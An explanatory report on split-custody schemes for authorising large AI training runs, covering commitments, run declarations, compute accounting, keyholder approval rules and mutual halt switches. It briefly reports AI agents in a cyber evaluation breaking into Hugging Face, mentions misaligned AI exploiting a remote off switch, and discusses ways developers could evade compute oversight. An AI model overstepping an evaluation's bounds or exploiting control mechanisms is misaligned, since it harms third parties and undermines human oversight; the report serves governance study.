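# Split-Custody Verification for Authorising Large AI Training Runs

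## What split custody means and where the proposals stand

Split custody is an arrangement in which no single party can authorise a large AI training run or rewrite the record of it afterwards. The developer that wants to train a model holds one key, one share of a key or one version of the record, and a regulator holds another. In a treaty between rival states, the inspected state takes the developer's place, and the other state or a joint body takes the regulator's. The run is authorised only if the separately held items fit together under a rule that both sides set in advance. "Split custody" is a descriptive label for these schemes, whose proposers write of multiparty control, operating licences or training verification.

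The schemes address a weakness in oversight that relies on developers' reports. Suppose a developer describes a planned run, the regulator raises no objection, and six months later the developer presents a finished model with an account of how it was trained. The regulator can check that the two documents agree, but the developer wrote both. The developer may have trained the model for twice as long as it said, changed the data halfway through, or left a second run out of both documents. Approval does not close this gap, because the regulator approved only a description of the run.

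A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, and after each small batch they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) uses that estimate and assumes an Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's size needs about 19 million chip-hours, or eleven weeks on 10,000 chips.

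During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment, so that it can resume after a hardware failure without starting over. The checkpoints, code, settings and order of the data make up the training transcript, the developer's full record of the run.

What follows relies mainly on two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits in the common SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, and the recipient can check that the document hasn't changed. A hash used this way is called a commitment. In practice, the developer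 adds a random number to the document before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key was used to sign that exact message. If someone alters the message, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not that the rightful owner used it or that the owner understood what the message described.

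### Two old tallies

Split custody is much older than computers. In Han dynasty China (206 BCE to 220 CE), the emperor and a commanding officer each held half of a small bronze tiger. Pins on the back of one half fitted notches on the other, and the officer accepted an order to move troops only if the emperor's half came with it, according to The Met's *Tally in the shape of a tiger (Hu fu)*. An earlier tally, from the county of Du near present-day Xi'an, has its rule inlaid in gold on the bronze. Shine's *An ancient Chinese artwork once used to regulate troop movement* explains that the ruler kept the right half and the governor of Du the left, and that moving more than 50 soldiers required both. If the beacon fires were burning, the governor could act without the ruler's half. This scheme had a size threshold and an emergency exception, and designers of AI schemes have to decide on both.

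If the two halves of the tally fitted, the officer knew only that the order had come with the ruler's half. In 257 BC the state of Qin was besieging Handan, the capital of Zhao. The king of Wei had sent a general with 100,000 men to relieve the city, but the general had stopped short of it. In the historian Sima Qian's account, which Shine retells, Lord Xinling of Wei had the king's concubine steal the king's half of the tally from the royal bedroom. The bronze halves fitted perfectly, and the army obeyed the order and marched, although the king had not agreed to it.

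The English Exchequer, the royal treasury, used split tallies for a different purpose, to record payments. A teller received a payment, wrote the amount in a book and sent a copy of the entry to the Tally Court. Clerks there cut notches for the sum across a wooden stick, then split the stick lengthwise through the notches. The payer took one half and the Exchequer kept the other. If either side later added a notch, the two halves would no longer match, and a substitute half was hard to pass off because its grain would differ from the original's.

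The tally stick protected a record against later changes by either holder, but it did not authorise anything. Like every modern version, it also offered no protection against an error in the original record. If the teller wrote down the wrong sum, the clerks cut that sum into both halves, and the halves still matched.

### Shares, joint signatures and double records

Three modern arrangements apply these ideas to computers. They are easy to confuse because in each, two parties hold things that have to fit together.

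One way to split custody is a threshold signature. The private key exists only as shares, and a set number of shareholders can together produce a signature without anyone assembling the key. The technique is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result jointly without showing one another their inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that joins the two fields, describes threshold signing as the most widely deployed use of multiparty computation on blockchains, where commercial services that hold customers' keys rely on it. Whoever checks the result sees one ordinary signature under one public key and, in many schemes, cannot tell which shareholders took part, so the number of shares required matters. If a developer, a regulator and an auditor hold one share each and any two shares suffice, the developer and the auditor can approve a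 run over the regulator's objection.

In a joint signature, the developer and the regulator each generate their own key rather than splitting a single one, and the approval is valid only if every required party has signed. The checker has to hold a list of public keys and the rule for combining them, which makes it more work to replace a signatory, but anyone can see afterwards exactly who approved.

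The remaining arrangement is a double record, in which the developer keeps the full training transcript and the regulator keeps commitments to it, received during the run. The commitments are tiny and reveal almost nothing, but if the developer swaps a checkpoint or deletes an inconvenient part of the training record, the transcript will no longer match them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes an early, related scheme that used hashes to certify a model. A company and a regulator also held shares of users' sensitive data, but the scheme's purpose was to check fairness, not to authorise training.

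Threshold and joint signatures, which descend from the tiger tally, control permission, while the double record, which descends from the tally stick, supports checking. Neither can replace the other. If both parties sign an approval for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer then trains to 10^26, the approval remains valid. Unless the chips themselves enforce the limit, only an independent record of the run could reveal the excess. If the regulator instead holds a complete set of commitments but no key, it may be able to use the developer's transcript to establish that the run was twice the permitted size, but only after the model exists. A commitment also doesn't show that a transcript is true, because it fixes a false one just as firmly.

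### From the start switch to operating licences

Researchers considered shared control of models before anyone proposed it for training runs. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic and colleagues, 2018) suggested dividing a model's parameters among several parties so that none could train or use it alone. Martic and colleagues chose this approach because they judged the cryptographic alternatives, multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption (calculating on data while it stays encrypted), too slow for training large networks. Speed is still a serious obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* puts the leading multiparty system for running language models at roughly five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) on a model with seven billion parameters, and training takes far more computation. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), model splitting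 had also received relatively little research.

Splitting the permission avoids this overhead. The parties sign a short message, which takes the same effort whatever the size of the run, and the chips then compute as usual. Sastry and colleagues proposed this form of the idea in February 2024, describing digital votes and vetoes that would distribute control over a metaphorical "start switch". Modified chips would begin processing only once all parties had cryptographically signed the workload, and the parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues cited as a precedent the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person, and they conceded that a veto could concentrate power as well as spread it. They also noted that a veto holder has to know enough about a run to judge it, and that much of this information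 is commercially sensitive.

The passage takes up only a few paragraphs of a long report. It describes the proposal as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and it deliberately omits most of the security and engineering detail.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the same mechanism for a different purpose, as part of a "Secure Chips Agreement". Under this treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that make advanced chips would withhold them from states outside an agreed inspection regime. In the third of four phases, the treaty could require multiparty control, among other features, on every advanced chip. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto", but he presents it as a safeguard against smuggling, since a diverted chip is of little use to its new owner if the other parties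 will not approve the work. This aim is more modest than judging whether each run is safe, because the signatories would need to know who has the chips but perhaps not much about the model.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, went furthest in specifying what would do the checking. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. It could block certain actions unless they were covered by an operating licence, a signed message from an authority. Some licences would cover a class of activity for a limited time. Others would cover one particular run, which "some authority or authorities" would have to sign. Petrie and colleagues list ways governments might share the power to license. A licence from any one of a group could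 suffice, or the chip could require signatures from a majority or from all. If any one government's licence is enough, a developer needs only one friendly government and nobody has a veto, so that version is not split custody. Unanimity gives every government a veto, while a majority rule gives no government a veto but still stops any of them from acting alone.

The same design could supply the double record. The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for the work they observe, and a receipt could include hashes of the training data, letting a developer later prove to an auditor which data it had used. Of the three proposals, this is the only one that describes a single device handling both permission and record.

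The three proposals made in fifteen months come from a small and overlapping group, so they are weaker evidence of growing support than they may appear. Belfield co-authored the 2024 report, and he cites earlier work by Aarne for the chip features on his list. The same design reached independently by a chip maker or a government would be more persuasive evidence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs received the lowest rating, which Ansari reserves for concepts without a clear route to implementation. Ansari writes that "no prototype exists" and lists questions nobody had resolved: how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory fails to respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approval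 step would add.

Ansari's ratings come from a review of published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and don't test what a determined team could build. Split custody's rating is also lower than the state of some of its parts would suggest. Threshold signing is a commercial product, and Ansari rates chip-level licensing and cryptographic records of training one step higher, as "requires R&D". Delay seems to be the smallest open problem, at least for a single approval at the start, since an eleven-week run can wait an hour for a signature. The harder problems are building a chip that reliably won't run unsigned work and establishing an institution whose signature the other side would accept.

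### What the law requires now

Under existing law, the size of a training run helps determine who must give the government information. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from the operators of very large computing clusters, but a second order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

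Ansari surveys all three and finds that each depends on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported runs. So none of the three gives a regulator a key, and a developer in any of these places can start a run of any size without a second signature. The EU's duties apply to the resulting model.

Rules of this kind could develop into a legal basis for a key. Belfield sketches a path on which developers first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval before they begin, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. Requiring approval would give the regulator the right to refuse a run, but not a way to check that the run on the machines was the one in the application.

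## Describing the run so that both sides can hold it to its description

A signature authorises only what the signed document describes. If the document describes the run only as "a large language model, to be trained this autumn", the developer can train almost anything under it, and nobody can later show a breach. Before they sign anything, the parties therefore need a run declaration that sets out what the developer will train, with which code, data and chips, and how much computation it may use.

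Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, on 20,000 chips that each do a useful 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Together the chips do 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. These figures are illustrative but realistic. The useful speed is about 40% of an H100's peak, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for large models at 20–60%.

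Erben and colleagues conclude that a developer knows enough to describe a run at the moment it commits its chips, between a few days and two weeks before training, because it then has a final configuration and a reliable compute estimate. That timing suits a duty to notify, but a regulator that has to approve the run would have little time to read the declaration. A draft declaration one to three months ahead would help, although its compute estimate would still be rough. A developer that updates one model continuously has no such moment and would have to declare a period of training instead.

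### What goes wrong when a field is vague

The code field has to identify one exact version of the training program and its settings, including the random seed, the number from which the program generates its "random" choices. A product name and version number aren't enough, because the developer can change the program without changing either. If the entry is vague and the regulator later repeats part of the training and gets a different result, the regulator can't tell whether the developer changed the run or only updated a software library.

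The declaration needs to specify the contents and order of the data batches, since the final weights depend on both. A description like "web text and licensed books" would let the developer slip in a large collection of software exploits in the third month. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a design for monitoring large training runs, suggests that the developer commit to the settings and data batches at the start, when it can't yet know which weights will result.

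Shavit concedes that this is hard to extend to forms of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own scored attempts, because those attempts don't exist beforehand. The gap is substantial, since Erben and colleagues note that reinforcement learning accounted for a significant portion of the training compute at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The declaration can at least fix the tasks and the scoring program, and the developer can commit to the attempts as the model produces them.

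If the declaration doesn't specify the starting weights, the developer can begin from a model it has already trained and report one long run as several short ones. Shavit proposes generating the starting weights from a known program and a short seed, so that anyone can regenerate them and confirm that no training had taken place. A developer that builds on an existing model should instead identify that model by its hash, however small the planned addition. EU guidelines are more lenient towards companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative threshold for such a company to take on a provider's duties is using more than a third of the original training compute. For the example run, that would exempt a modification of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than all of GPT-4's training.

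The declaration needs to list the chips' serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the hardware. The description "20,000 H100s" alone would fit a second cluster next door equally well, and an inspector who picked out a chip could not tell which run it belonged to. Some chips will fail during the 145-day run, so the declaration also needs a rule for replacements.

Without an end date, the permission never expires. Thirty extra days on the example's chips would add about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers state a minimum and a maximum duration, which is more practical than a single date because chips stand idle during repairs.

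The evaluations field should specify the tests, the checkpoints they will be run on, and who will run them. A vague entry such as "appropriate safety testing" allows the developer to choose an easy test, or to test only the finished model, when it is too late to stop the run. Erben and colleagues add that a regulator could ask the developer to predict the results beforehand. If the predictions are badly wrong, the developer doesn't understand its model well, and the regulator might impose further conditions.

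If the condition is "training stops if dangerous capabilities emerge", the parties can dispute whether it has been met while training continues. Shavit describes a more usable kind of rule, in which a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code may not be trained beyond a set score on a named benchmark. The parties also have to specify in the declaration who reads the score and what stopping means, since halting the chips still leaves the developer with the latest checkpoint.

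### Counting the compute budget

A budget of 10^26 FLOP sounds exact, but the same run can yield quite different totals under published counting rules. The developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of the peak that they achieved. Alternatively, it can start from the model, using

FLOP = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. The model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter as it processes a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Even the unit needs defining: Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP to match the way chip makers usually report speed, and anyone who counted it as one would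 halve the total.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and take their harmonic mean. They warn that the two can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Those margins are far too wide for a signed budget, though they may be tolerable for deciding who has to file a report. With a margin of a factor of two, a developer could hide a second run as large as the first. The parties would have to choose one formula and write its inputs into the declaration.

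The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its own counting rules in an *Issue Brief*. They accept a hardware estimate that multiplies chip-days by peak speed, with no mention of utilisation. The example run, on H100s, comes to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by that method. The rules leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. This makes sense for a measure of capability, because the repeated work doesn't improve the model. But a meter on the chip would register it, and repeating all of the model's forward calculations adds about a third to the total. A declaration that chips or inspectors are to enforce should therefore state chip-hours, about 69 million for the example run, as well as FLOP.

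The rules also differ on what counts as part of a run. The Forum and Erben and colleagues both exclude discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer trains and then abandons. If the developer ran the last tenth of the example three times and kept the best result, the two rejected attempts would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP that neither would count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the compute a project uses, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. This is the better starting point for authorisation because the developer still has the rejected models and could resume training them.

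Training on another model's output causes a similar dispute. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, but the EU guidelines include it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Most policies count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute. But the EU adds the teacher's compute to the student's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

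The parties don't have to settle all of these disputes if the declaration itemises the budget, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends. If it lists main training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, abandoned branches and any teacher model separately, each side can apply its own rule to the same numbers.

The two sides do have to agree on a tolerance. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which in the example is about a week of training. Today's outside readings are not accurate enough to enforce so narrow a margin. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* estimates the FLOP of workloads on two older Nvidia chips from signals such as power use, without seeing the code. The median error was 10.4% on ordinary workloads, and one workload built to deceive the estimator caused a 41% underestimate.

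### Fixing a field without showing it

A complete declaration would give a regulator or a rival state much of what makes the model valuable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements on AI. Commitments ease this tradeoff because the developer can fix a field's value now and reveal it later.

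The parties first agree on an exact file format, because "10^26" and "1e26" mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. The developer then hashes the file, m, together with a long secret random number, r, called a salt. It gives the regulator the result, c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function. To open this commitment months later, the developer hands over r and m, and the regulator checks that they hash to c.

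A commitment is binding if the developer can't find a different file and salt that give the same c, and hiding if nobody can work out the file from c. Without a salt, a hash doesn't hide a guessable fact. Suppose the developer hashes only its FLOP budget, rounded to two significant figures and between 10^24 and 10^28. A laptop can hash all 360 possible values in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. With a secret 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to guess the salt as well. Each field needs its own salt, because opening a field reveals its salt.

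Binding is the easier property to break, because a cheating developer can choose both files and only needs their hashes to match. For a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search for such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, compared with 2^256 to find an input that produces a given hash. In 2017 researchers produced two PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Rival states that distrust each other's choice of hash function can combine one from each side so that the commitment holds as long as either function is sound.

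A regulator that signs a declaration with a sealed field approves the field's contents without seeing them. It knows that the developer can't change them, but not whether they are acceptable. The regulator should therefore be able to read the budget, dates, chips, evaluations and stopping conditions when it signs. The code and data can stay sealed if the parties have agreed how and when to check them.

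Training data may fill a million files, and the developer may have to show one without showing the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible with little extra data. For 1,048,576 (2^20) files, the developer makes a salted hash of each, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. After 20 rounds one hash remains, the root, and the regulator needs to keep only that. To open a file, the developer supplies the file, its salt and the 20 hashes it was paired with on the path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The regulator repeats the 20 steps and checks that the result matches the root. This proves that the file was in the declaration, but not that the declaration was complete.

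### An escrow for nuclear sites

Arms-control researchers have worked on how to make the same kind of sealed declaration complete. The United States had asked North Korea for a full account of its nuclear sites and weapons, which would also serve as a list of targets if talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole account at the outset and reveal it site by site.

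They lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, and give each of the 151,200 points its own place in a Merkle tree. Each point holds a commitment to either the details of a site or a statement that nothing is there. Only about 100 to 200 points would hold a site. Without salts, every empty point would have the same hash, which would reveal which points hold sites.

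Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The outer layer also contains the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. At the start of negotiations, North Korea would publish only the root. It would open a site's outer layer when the talks had advanced far enough, and would open the inner layer before inspectors arrived to count what was there.

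Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might want to choose the order of the sites, beginning with those the Americans already know about. Random selection would give the inspectors more confidence. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators for a similar task, choosing which missile silos a state should show to be empty.

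Because every point on the map has an entry, North Korea can also prove what it did not declare. If the United States suspects a hidden site, it names the coordinates and North Korea reveals the entry for that point. If the entry describes a site, an inspection can follow later. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is going on there.

A run declaration could use the same approach for chips, with one entry for every chip the developer owns, marked as part of the run or not. The developer could then prove that a particular chip was outside the run without listing the others. Philippe and colleagues also suggest signing each new commitment together with the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can drop an earlier version unnoticed. The developer could use this method to amend the declaration, for example to record a replaced chip or a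 later end date.

The challenge procedure would be harder to copy. It works only if the United States has an independent reason to suspect a location, which satellites can supply for a missile base but not for an undeclared run in a known data centre. As Shavit observes, training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a harmful one, and the two differ at most in code and data.

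## Choosing who holds a key and what happens when they disagree

A run declaration takes effect only after someone with the power to refuse it has agreed to it. The parties who might hold that power have different interests and different knowledge of the run, and the rule for combining their signatures determines which of them the others can overrule.

### Who might hold a key

The developer knows the run best but wants it to go ahead, so its signature doesn't restrain the developer. The signature still ties the developer to the declaration, because the developer can't later claim that a contractor submitted the wrong file. It also prevents anyone else from submitting a run in the developer's name.

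A national regulator doesn't profit from the model, but it has reasons to err in both directions. Voters will blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom for blocking a useful model, which pushes it towards refusal. Industry lobbying and a government's wish to stay ahead of foreign rivals push it towards consent. To decide well, it needs the unsealed fields of the declaration, the test results of earlier models, and engineers who can interpret them.

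An independent auditor is more likely to have those engineers and could read the sealed code under a confidentiality agreement. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that often refuses to authorise runs will run out of clients. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

Cloud providers already control the machines they rent out. They know who each customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, which is enough to enforce a compute budget but not to judge the code. Sastry and colleagues would have regulation set the conditions for access and providers enforce them, because profit gives providers a reason to grant too much access if they decide for themselves. Some developers train in their own data centres, where the provider's key would be a second key for the developer.

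The chip maker has a similar interest in keeping large customers happy. Sastry and colleagues sketch a clerical role for it, in which the regulator periodically renews each chip's licence and the chip maker administers the system. The chip maker needs only the chips' serial numbers and a way to recognise a genuine licence to do this.

A rival state is the key holder least likely to approve a bad run as a favour, but also the most likely to refuse a good one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and that it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. A Chinese veto used to slow competitors would have nothing to do with safety, and an American veto over Chinese runs could be abused in the same way. The rival would also receive details of the run that its own developers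 would want.

Narrowing the question makes both problems smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that limits training by FLOP thresholds. A state that only has to decide whether a run is under a threshold needs chip counts and running times, not the code, and has less room to refuse on a pretext. Reciprocity might also help. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) imagines two institutes that each fear the other's risk-taking and so give each other some direct control over how they use a new technology. Each then has to expect the other to answer an unfair refusal with one of its own.

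An international body would have no model of its own to favour, but its staff and budget would come from states that do. It would need enough information to apply one standard to every developer, which would make its files among the industry's most valuable targets for theft.

### Comparing the approval rules

Suppose each holder can sign 99% of the times it is asked, and an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of any one key. Suppose also that the holders are independent, so one holder's failure makes no other failure more likely.

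If two holders must both sign, an approval is possible 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. An attacker needs both keys, so the chance of a forged approval is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. If any two of three may sign, an approval is possible with all three holders present or with any one missing:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 99.97%.

The same sum for the attacker, who now has three pairs of keys to choose from, gives

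0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.03%.

The third holder therefore cuts failed requests from about one in 50 to one in 3,400, and triples the risk of forgery.

If a run needs only one approval at the start, a failed request means a short wait. Failed requests are a bigger problem when approval must be renewed repeatedly. If the 145-day example run needs 20 weekly renewals, the chance that all of them succeed on the first attempt is about 67% when both of two keyholders must sign and 99.4% when any two of three can.

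The scheme is meant to restrain the developer, which will always use its own key, but these figures treat it as another honest holder whose key an outsider might steal. The last column of the table gives the chance that a developer could obtain an approval dishonestly if every other key carries the same 1% risk.

| Rule | Approval possible | Outsider forges it | Developer forges it |
|---|---|---|---|
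| Developer and regulator both sign | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Developer, regulator and auditor all sign | 97.03% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Any two of developer, regulator and auditor | 99.97% | 0.03% | 1.99% |
| Regulator plus either of the other two | 98.99% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Any three of five governments | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The two-of-three rule is the easiest of these rules for a dishonest developer to defeat. The developer already holds one key, so it needs only one more signature, and it wouldn't have to forge that signature if it could persuade the auditor to sign. The rule suits three parties who are all guarding against the same thief, but not an applicant and two reviewers. Requiring the regulator's signature plus any one other restores the regulator's veto, but approval then depends on the regulator being reachable, so availability falls to about 99%.

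The better way to cover for an absent regulator is to appoint a deputy with the same duties, such as a second office whose signature counts as the regulator's. If either office can sign, at least one is available 99.99% of the time, but an attacker then needs only one of the two keys and has a 1.99% chance of getting one.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept approval by a majority of the five governments, even though it looks best in theory, because the other's allies could outvote it. Three allied governments could approve a run by one of their own companies while the other two objected. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but all five governments would be available only 95.1% of the time, and any of them could refuse for any reason.

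The weakest assumption is that keys are compromised independently. Suppose the holders all buy the same signing device, and there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it that opens every key. The risk of a forged approval rises to 0.51% if two of two holders must sign, and 0.53% if two of three must. The shared flaw accounts for nearly all of that risk, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Using separate suppliers, staff and sites would improve security more than requiring an extra signature.

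Keyholders can also make the same error of judgement. If the regulator and the auditor both rely on a summary that the developer wrote, one false sentence can mislead them both, however well they guard their keys. An auditor that depends on the developer for its income is not independent of the developer, and a chip maker is not fully independent of the regulator, because it has to obey the laws of the regulator's country.

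### Silence, refusal and appeal

The parties have to settle in advance what happens if a holder doesn't answer, a question that Ansari lists as unresolved. If silence stops the run, any holder can block it without giving a reason, and so can anyone who takes a holder offline. If silence lets the run continue, the developer gains whenever the regulator is overworked or unreachable. American drug regulation uses the second default. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. That works for an agency with a large staff and the legal power to stop a trial later, but a new AI regulator might have neither.

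Stopping by default does little harm to a training run. Before the run starts, a key holder's silence only delays it. During the run, the developer can resume from the last checkpoint, so a one-day halt in the example wastes a day's use of 20,000 chips, or about 0.7% of the planned chip-hours. Stopping chips that serve customers is more dangerous, and Sastry and colleagues warn that disabling computing infrastructure could cause large financial losses and even threaten lives. Stopping by default should therefore not apply to a model that a hospital is using.

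If licences expire, the holders have to renew their consent, and the developer can do only a limited amount of training after a holder changes its mind. In the example run, that limit is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP with weekly licences and about four times as much with 30-day licences. Shorter licences give the regulator more control but make the run more vulnerable to brief outages. One compromise is a 30-day licence that the parties can renew from the twentieth day, so that the regulator can be silent for ten days without affecting the run.

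Ten days would cover a broken server but not a political failure such as the US federal government shutdown of late 2025, which lasted 43 days. An agency with 99% availability would be out of action for only three or four days a year, but that shutdown could have made it miss a whole renewal period. The deputy office would have closed too, unless it had separate funding.

Emergency powers to halt a run can be broader than those to start one. One holder might be able to halt a run alone for, say, 72 hours, after which the run resumes unless a second holder confirms the halt. This lets a regulator act on a sudden warning without having an indefinite veto. An emergency power to start a run without the usual signatures is riskier, because the developer has an incentive to claim an emergency. The exception on the Du tally depended on beacon fires, which other people could see. A modern exception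 needs an equally public trigger, a low compute limit and a review afterwards.

A key holder that refuses to authorise a run should have to name the field of the declaration it objects to and say what change would satisfy it. This makes a pretext harder to maintain. However, a state may be unable to explain a refusal without exposing its spies, for example if they have found an undeclared data centre.

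The developer also needs a way to appeal. A court can order a domestic regulator to sign but cannot produce the signature. If the regulator defies the order, the chips stay idle unless an appeal panel holds a key that can substitute for the regulator's. That gives attackers one more key to steal. No court can compel rival states to sign, so a deadlock between them lasts until they negotiate or one of them leaves the treaty.

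### Does a veto restrain power or concentrate it?

Sastry and colleagues argue that a shared start switch makes it harder for a lone actor to impose an enormous risk on everyone else, and they cite work by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg on this problem. Suppose ten developers are each considering a run that is too dangerous, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead and exposes everyone to the danger is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

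If five parties can each veto a training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one, they will block 23% of safe runs. Sastry and colleagues point out that well-meant vetoes have often prevented desirable progress, including progress towards the goals they were meant to serve. A party that wants something in return for its signature will refuse more often than one that only makes honest mistakes.

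So the number of vetoes should depend on whether it is worse to wrongly allow a run or to wrongly block one. A 23% chance of losing a good model could be acceptable for a run that might cause a catastrophe, but it is too high for ordinary commercial training. This is a reason to set the compute threshold high and give few parties a veto.

The dispute is also about when the veto should apply. Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, has argued for requiring authorisation before training, not only before release. A rule that applies only at release comes too late if someone steals the weights or the developer uses the model internally before then. It can also come too late to prevent incidents during testing. According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

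Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to judge the size of the run and the developer's security and rules for stopping. It would probably refuse some harmless runs and approve some dangerous ones. Expiring licences reduce this problem, because the regulator can approve the first month on the plan alone and later months on tests of the checkpoints.

### Plan A's mutual halt

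The best-known recent proposal for a shared veto is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks the United States and China should do, not what it expects them to do. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he adds that the chips would eventually have cryptographic software that either country could use to halt their work at any time.

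This amounts to a rule that both states must consent, with silence counting as consent. It makes a malicious halt easier than a forged approval. If each key has an independent 1% risk of being compromised, an attacker would have a 0.01% chance of getting both and forging a joint approval, but a 1.99% chance of getting at least one, which is enough to halt everything. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even misaligned AI systems, might exploit a remote off switch.

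The halt is mainly a deterrent against breaking the treaty. During the slowdown, chips and forbidden software techniques would pile up, and whoever abandoned the deal could use them all at once. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, this is why the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal fails, the new computing capacity is lost too, partly through kill switches controlled by the rival.

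Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, regards the mutual version as a big improvement on a switch that lets its owners shut down other people's computers while exempting their own. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Buterin's description of a "global compute winter" that any one of a few actors could trigger. This partly addresses the worry about a rival's incentives, since a state that pressed the button would lose its own computing too, though it would lose less if it were behind. Alexander thinks an enforced tie would appeal to China because China is losing the race.

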